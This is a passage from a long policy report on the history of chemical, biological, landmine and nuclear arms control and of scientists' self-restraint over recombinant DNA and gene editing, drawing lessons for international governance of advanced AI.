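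Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* reports that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from a trench that Ukraine says a Russian drone attacked. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reports that Dutch military intelligence also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces. Russia denies the charges, and its representative accuses Ukraine of using such chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

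The laboratory results show that tear gas was present but not who used it. The OPCW cannot open an investigation on its own, and its members have authorized it to name culprits only in Syria. In November 2026, 34 states and the European Union called on it to identify those responsible in Ukraine. Western governments have meanwhile imposed sanctions.

The war in Ukraine also supports the view that armies had refrained from using gas largely because it was not very useful. The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* describes Russian troops using gas to drive soldiers out of shelters so that conventional weapons can hit them, a tactic from the First World War. Gas became somewhat useful again once the front was static and cheap drones could drop it precisely, and reports of its use multiplied. However, these reports concern mainly irritants, not nerve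 agents, even though Ukraine has no chemical arsenal with which to retaliate. A lingering taboo, or fear of how other governments would react, may explain why Russia has gone no further.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has 187 members but no inspection agency. Since 1987, members have been expected to send annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. A support office with three full-time staff helps manage these reports.

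The Soviet Union signed the convention, became one of its three depositary governments, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its main organisation, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Wasil and colleagues report that it ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled enormous quantities of germs, including anthrax and smallpox. Its scientists prepared some of these germs for delivery by intercontinental missile.

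Western governments got a hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Outsiders had no right to inspect, and they argued about the cause for more than a decade. The scale of the programme became clear only when senior scientists left. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek went to the United States in 1992. Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too. Inspections in both countries might have corrected that mistake and exposed the Soviet breach.

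Experts began to study possible checks in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting draft protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons. American officials argued that the checks would miss violations, because a country could hide its work in facilities it didn't have to declare. They also feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets. Broader inspections could have caught more violations, but they would also have put more secrets at risk, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

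A military stock of nerve gas weighs many tonnes and needs special factories, but a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial. Negotiators therefore found it easier to design checks for chemical weapons than for biological ones, which explains some of the difference between the two treaties.

The chemical weapons ban has a stronger record than the biological weapons ban on possession, but a weaker one on use in war. Inspectors watched the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents and raised doubts about Syria's declaration within about a year, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for some 16 years. However, several governments have used gas since 1972, while no army is known to have waged large-scale biological warfare since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. Inspections cannot explain why biological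 weapons have been used less, because the biological ban has no inspectors. A more likely reason is that germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and may infect the attacker's own side.

### Five agreements compared

Wasil and colleagues studied these two conventions and three other arrangements to draw lessons for governing AI. They compared each one's purpose, powers and decision-making, and looked at an important case of non-compliance.

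| Agreement | Means of checking | Main breach or dispute | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | International inspectors | Iran's secret programme | Exiled opponents exposed it in 2002 |
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms | Mutual inspections, satellites, data exchange | Russia stopped inspections | Russia did so openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors | Syria kept and used gas | Reports of attacks, then OPCW investigations |
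| Biological Weapons Convention | Voluntary reports | Soviet weapons programme | Defectors |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Exchange of information | Russia obstructed updates to the control lists | Other members saw it happen |

They conclude that strong verification is essential and that an AI agreement will probably need it. They also find that members that lead in a technology usually receive extra influence. The OPCW, for example, reserves council seats for states with advanced chemical industries. Agreements can attract members by sharing peaceful uses of the technology, and they need expert staff to keep up with technical change. Requiring everyone's consent makes deadlock more likely, and an agency that can only report violations depends on others to punish them.

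The conclusion about verification is sensible, but five cases chosen for their relevance cannot establish it. In two of them, outsiders or defectors exposed the secret programme rather than official inspectors, even though one of the programmes, Iran's, was already subject to inspection. That suggests an AI agreement should protect people who report violations from inside a company or government laboratory, whatever technical checks it has. Syria's case also shows that detecting cheating may not stop it, since inspectors found strong signs of cheating early and Syria still continued.

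### Landmines: a ban without the largest military powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Campaigners and sympathetic governments completed it without waiting for the United States, Russia, China or India, none of which has joined. It permits antivehicle mines, so armies kept a partial substitute. The treaty has no inspectorate. Instead, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes an annual survey called Landmine Monitor.

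The treaty's clearest effect has been on stockpiles. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which presents the latest survey, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Of the 162 members, 157 say they have none left, while Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in breach of the treaty. Since 1999, 32 members have cleared all known minefields from their territory.

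The treaty's influence on countries that haven't joined is harder to judge. The United States made little use of antipersonnel mines for decades after 1991, but it had already stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) notes that the United States seemingly abandoned its export ban in late 2024, when it announced two transfers to Ukraine. The Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmines in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026.

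The International Committee of the Red Cross credits the treaty with dramatically reducing casualties. Landmine Monitor recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though part of the fall must be due to the end of wars in places such as Angola. The figure had risen to 6,929 by 2025, but this is a poor measure of whether members comply. Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, and casualties in Syria rose because refugees were returning to land that was already contaminated (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026).

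The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and improvised mines, many of them laid by armed groups that cannot join a treaty between states. MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) counts 1,540 casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total. This narrower figure is also discouraging, because it was three times the 2020 figure.

### The European withdrawals

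In 2025 the treaty lost members for the first time. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and by late February 2026 all five had left. They cited the security situation in their region after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mines appeal to a small army that must defend a long land border, and Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

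Two of the five already plan to rearm on a large scale. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number destroyed under the treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and plans to start producing a million in 2028.

The treaty's rules encouraged them to leave early. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) explains that a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country has gone to war in the meantime. The rule is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also means that a government that fears invasion must leave while still at peace. Ukraine had missed that chance. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty for the duration of the war, although the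 treaty does not allow this. It has since produced mines and dropped some from drones.

### Military value and taboo

All five of these states remain in the chemical and biological weapons conventions, even though Russia has been accused of using gas in Ukraine. This is the closest the history comes to a controlled comparison, because the same governments, facing the same enemy in the same year, left the landmine ban and kept the other two. It suggests that a ban is most at risk when members come to believe they need the weapon to survive. Public disapproval did little to stop the withdrawals, though more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern and at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them.

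The comparison with landmines doesn't settle whether the chemical and biological bans survived because the weapons are of little use or because people find them abhorrent. European generals have good reasons to prefer mines to nerve gas, but a minister who proposed a nerve-gas programme would also face far greater outrage than one who proposed minefields.

A weapon's lack of military usefulness and the stigma against it can also reinforce each other. An army that doesn't need a weapon loses nothing by condemning it, and once a weapon is considered shameful, armies stop spending money on it, so it remains less useful than it might have become. Separating the two effects would require a weapon that armies badly wanted but the public abhorred, or a useless one that nobody objected to.

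Governments expect advanced AI to have great military value, so if chemical weapons disappeared from most arsenals because they were of little use, their history is little reason to hope for a ban on the most powerful AI systems. If the taboo against them mattered more, campaigners could try to create one for AI, as opponents of autonomous weapons are already doing. But the three modern treaties came after people had seen what gas, germs and mines do to their victims. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned a weapon no one had yet used, and it lasted less than 16 years.

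## Nuclear weapons: rejected international control and the partial limits that followed

Governments began negotiating over nuclear weapons within months of their first use. They first considered banning national ownership and giving an international body a monopoly on the dangerous parts of the industry. That failed, and in later decades, under different political conditions, they agreed on narrower limits on testing, ownership, exports and the number of weapons.

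### The plan for an international monopoly

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee that prepared the American position. A panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, did most of the committee's work. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's leading scientist.

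The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. The report rejected a scheme in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have had to judge each government's intentions.

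This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any government that enriched uranium on its own would have broken the rules, whatever reason it gave. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, defines a weapon by its purpose. The panel also wanted to spread the Authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

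Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the commission in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Under his plan, the Authority would first survey raw materials and establish its controls. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once these controls worked. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. His proposal also kept the veto.

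Each side proposed a plan under which the other would take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and stopped the Soviet bomb programme while America kept its bombs. Gromyko's would have removed the American lead before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. The veto mattered less than the speeches suggested, because no UN vote could have punished a great power without risking war. In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

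Hatz reviews several explanations for the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe add the growing hostility between the two countries, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. But Stalin might have refused even a fairer offer, since he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and his spies were already sending him secrets from the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The case shows how hard it is to persuade a rival to stop while it is behind, but it provides little evidence of how a ban would have worked if both powers had accepted it.

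### Test bans

Public alarm about radioactive fallout made a more modest agreement possible for the first time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans eventually asked for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In 1963 the three governments settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory.

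The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not join and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, but governments have mostly behaved as if it had. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What the test-ban treaty is"), 179 states have ratified it, but it still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 named states required for it to take effect. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has done so, most recently in 2017.

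More than 90% of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring sites are in operation. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, told Chernenko that Russia still operates its 32 sites and shares their data (*«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, "It worries me when states entertain a return to nuclear testing"). However, on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

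President Trump said in 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing for the first time since 1992, claiming that Russia and China were testing in secret. Both countries deny it. Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* reported in November 2026 that Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty organization's Preparatory Commission, had warned of a "domino effect" if any major power resumed testing. Accusations of secret testing are hard to check because a country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives meant to make such tests easier to detect. Underground tests are easier to detect now than in 1963, when the difficulty of detecting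 them prevented a full ban, but small ones may still escape detection.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and export controls

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

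The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether its non-nuclear members are keeping their promise not to build weapons. Each of them declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras to see whether any has gone missing. This method works poorly against a government that hides a separate supply. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but members can decline to sign it. Wasil and colleagues explain that when inspectors find a violation, the agency's 35-member board can only refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

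Of the 31 to 38 states that considered or began a weapons programme, ten built weapons and nine have them now, so roughly seven in ten never built any. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint. American military protection made a bomb less necessary for Japan and West Germany, and American pressure helped end programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty may also look more effective than it was because states with less interest in weapons were more likely to join, a bias political scientists have tried to correct for statistically.

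Export controls closed part of a gap that the bargain had opened. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree to require buyers to accept inspections and to be especially careful about selling equipment that can make bomb material. In 1992 they extended the rules to dual-use goods such as specialised machine tools.

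Pakistan still got the bomb. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company. His network bought parts from firms in Europe and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls probably made such programmes slower and more expensive, but they did not stop a government willing to pay.

### Iran and the strain on the treaty

Iran is the treaty's hardest current case. After its secret programme came to light in 2002, the Security Council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, arguing that it was too weak, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, then began to exceed them.

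By the time Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so the agency can't verify what happened to the stockpile. Iran maintains that its programme is peaceful.

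A second war began in February 2026. The IAEA's board demanded access in June, over the opposition of Russia, China and Niger, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for it in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In late November a senior Iranian lawmaker said that members of parliament had drafted bills to leave the NPT and would pass one quickly if the state decided to withdraw (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

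The 2015 agreement collapsed because a party that disliked its terms withdrew, not because inspectors missed something. The later bombing damaged Iran's facilities but left outsiders knowing less about its most highly enriched uranium. Defenders of the strikes can reply that destroying centrifuges matters more than tracking the uranium, and whether they are right depends largely on where that uranium is.

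The dispute also affected the conference that reviews the treaty every few years, which in May 2026 ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The chairman did not say who had blocked the text, but *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. The failed draft no longer called for new American-Russian arms talks, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). The treaty remains in force, but *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds members still divided over all three parts of the original bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

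### Caps on American and Russian arsenals

In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier that if both countries built missile defences and then more missiles to overcome them, they would incur "colossal costs" and be no safer. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the first arms limits to this letter. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and a treaty signed the same day restricted missile defences. But the freeze did not cover warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile, and the Soviet stockpile grew until 1986.

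Later treaties went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, START I cut long-range forces from 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

| | Peak | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 31,000 warheads (1967) | About 4,000 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | About 40,000 (1986) | About 4,000 |
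| World | About 70,000 (1986) | 12,241 (January 2025) |

The world total includes several thousand retired warheads that await dismantling, while the recent national figures leave them out.

It is unclear how much of this fall the treaties caused. The steepest cuts came as the Cold War ended, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. Perkovich thinks the sceptics' old joke that rivals can agree on arms control only when they no longer need it is half right, because negotiations can also improve relations. He adds that American military leaders usually wanted money for other weapons in return for supporting treaties. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the arms talks were being used to push Congress into buying more arms.

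New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the treaty's limits. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes President Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year, which the United States did not take up. American officials objected to a treaty that did not include China or cover Russia's short-range weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

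China has at least 600 warheads and has been adding about 100 a year (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). It refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Russia wants Britain and France included. Limits are also harder to set among three powers than between two. Perkovich explains that the United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, but a force that large looks threatening to each of them separately.

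Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Reagan and Gorbachev made a similar declaration in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. No treaty currently limits the two largest arsenals.

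### Why nobody has used the bomb since 1945

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for restraint between nuclear powers. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that these powers behave cautiously toward one another because even a small chance of nuclear attack outweighs almost anything they could win.

This explains less about wars against countries without the bomb. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as illegitimate, and that this view helped restrain them in Vietnam. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. Argentina had seized territory from a nuclear power, which suggests that its generals did not expect a nuclear reply.

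These cases don't prove that a taboo prevented nuclear use. North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, and in the Falklands conventional weapons were enough. Survey evidence also suggests that public revulsion is shallower than many people assume. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that nearly 60% of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. But approving a strike in a survey is easier than ordering one, and presidents have been more reluctant than this result would predict. Deterrence was probably the main restraint between the superpowers, while the norm mattered more in wars with weaker enemies.

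### A prohibition without the nuclear powers

Other governments returned to the idea of a ban because they were frustrated with slow disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's (United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*). It has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it.

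All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended on 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty's members agreed on a programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests and warned of the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. Nearly all the members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the ban has not removed any warheads.

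Its supporters hope to stigmatise the weapons over time, as campaigners did with landmines. But the landmine treaty had members with stockpiles to destroy, and nuclear-armed governments consider nuclear weapons far more important to their survival than mines.

### Whether moderation succeeded

Moderation did better than many people expected in 1960, judged by how many states have the bomb, how many warheads exist and how often anyone has used one. But the remaining arsenals could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and more if smoke from burning cities ruined harvests.

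Eighty-one years without nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44%. At 2% a year, it would still be about 19%. So we cannot tell from the record alone whether the system is safe or whether it is dangerous and we have been moderately lucky. Several close calls, notably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, suggest that luck played some part.

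This also does not show that the Baruch Plan would have been better. Without national arsenals, countries would still have known how to build nuclear weapons, and a serious crisis could have started a race to rearm. The partial limits were what rivals would accept, and they were worth having. They look inadequate mainly in comparison with the Baruch Plan, which was never put into practice.

### The nuclear analogy in AI research

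AI researchers draw lessons from almost every stage of this history, and those who study the 1940s disagree about secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research quiet, and Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets even from Los Alamos. He argues that AI developers therefore should not postpone safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can itself damage decision-making and the trust that cooperation requires.

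Other proposals adapt nuclear strategy to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Atoms for Peace, would share the benefits of AI among states that regulate it and restrict supplies to states that do not join. Hatz notes that such clubs could draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that they divide the world into privileged and excluded countries.

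The IAEA is one of the most popular models for an international AI body, although critics point out that its enforcement has often been weak. Because software is so hard to track, several researchers suggest controlling advanced chips, which are physical and come from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues develop this idea but concede that chips are an imperfect parallel to nuclear material. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Once somebody releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, others can also copy it without repeating the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium.

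Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and conclude that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They doubt that the leading AI powers will agree on much until they see a similar benefit in mutual restraint. This reading of the nuclear case is plausible but discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence from being built at all. The Baruch Plan, the one serious attempt to stop the nuclear race at its start, failed, and the superpowers accepted limits on nuclear weapons only after they had built them.

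## Research halted or limited by scientists: recombinant DNA, gene editing and pathogens

Biologists, unlike the nuclear powers, have several times stopped research early, before anyone was hurt and usually before any law required it. Their restraint has held to different degrees in recombinant DNA, heritable gene editing, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules).

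### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His team also considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might infect people and give them cancer. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* experiment.

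Berg's decision did not bind other scientists. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to splice DNA into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists who then asked for plasmids were planning the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until researchers had assessed the hazards or learned to contain them (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signatories admitted that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and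 that the halt would hold back worthwhile research. They also proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three days of technical talks and quarrels. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without strict rules. On the third evening, a law professor alarmed the audience by explaining how courts might hold them liable for accidents. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people opposed it when Berg called for a vote the next day.

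The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most research resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as air locks. Researchers would also take biological precautions by using weakened bacteria and plasmids that could not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
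|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Joining DNA from microbes that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access | Joining DNA from microbes that do not normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened microbes | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested microbes | The riskier work with disease-causing organisms |
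| Too high for now | None judged good enough | Copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

The Asilomar meeting therefore replaced the moratorium with rules that allowed most experiments under restrictions and prohibited a short list of others. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main funder, adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules the day after it ended.

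The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required them to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

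These rules became looser as evidence accumulated. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic pathogen, and the NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that Asilomar's protocols remain in force in the United States, but they now place few constraints on recombinant DNA work, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

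### Why biologists complied

As far as historians know, every laboratory observed the 1974 pause. The field was small, and those who asked for the pause included the method's inventors and several future Nobel laureates. Most experiments could continue, and Grace reports that the signatories kept the list of restricted experiments short partly so that others would accept it. The pause lasted about seven months, and everyone knew it would soon be reconsidered at a meeting.

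Public funding mattered more after the original pause, which the NIH had not enforced. The NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the 1976 guidelines. It could not compel private companies to follow them, but according to Grace, companies did so because of social pressure and because they could afford good safety equipment. Biologists also feared that if they didn't write their own rules, legislators would write stricter ones. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT, but no federal bill to regulate it became law.

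Scientists complied less reliably once they were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Genentech, a new company, avoided many of the restrictions by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. More scientists might well have violated the pause if it had lasted until they were close to producing insulin.

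### Criticisms of Asilomar

Scientists with an interest in resuming the research decided whether it was safe. Berg chose the final list of participants for the Asilomar conference himself. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed it. Grace adds that several leading participants noticed colleagues judging their own experiments safe while accepting that other people's might not be. In an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the scholar Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and that people celebrate it too readily as a model.

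The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that they expected the subject to provoke alarm and justified the omission by citing the Biological Weapons Convention. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later called their trust in the treaty somewhat naive (Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). The Soviet Union was already violating it. More discussion of weapons at Asilomar would probably not have changed Soviet conduct, because a professional code has little influence on scientists whose government orders them to work in secret.

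The most important objection is that the danger may never have existed. Grace concludes that the feared hazards were close to non-existent, though she leaves open whether scientists could have known this in 1975. Asilomar is therefore evidence that researchers can agree to stop and then agree on rules, but not that such rules prevent a disaster. One of the safeguards, a weakened *E. coli*, turned out to be hardier than its designers believed.

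Grace gives an example of how much the value of precautions would have depended on the type of harm. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and precautions halve the rate. If escapes cause only stomach aches, the precautions prevent half the illness, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The 1974 pause was still sensible, because it had few drawbacks and nobody yet knew how serious the risk was.

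### Heritable gene editing

The CRISPR technique, which scientists developed in 2012 and 2013, made it much easier to change chosen genes. If doctors edit an embryo, the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos, and they did not name anyone to decide when the conditions had been met.

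Less than three years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. The medical case for the editing was poor, since doctors already had simple ways to prevent a father from passing HIV to his children. The editing had also produced genetic changes that nobody had tested in people.

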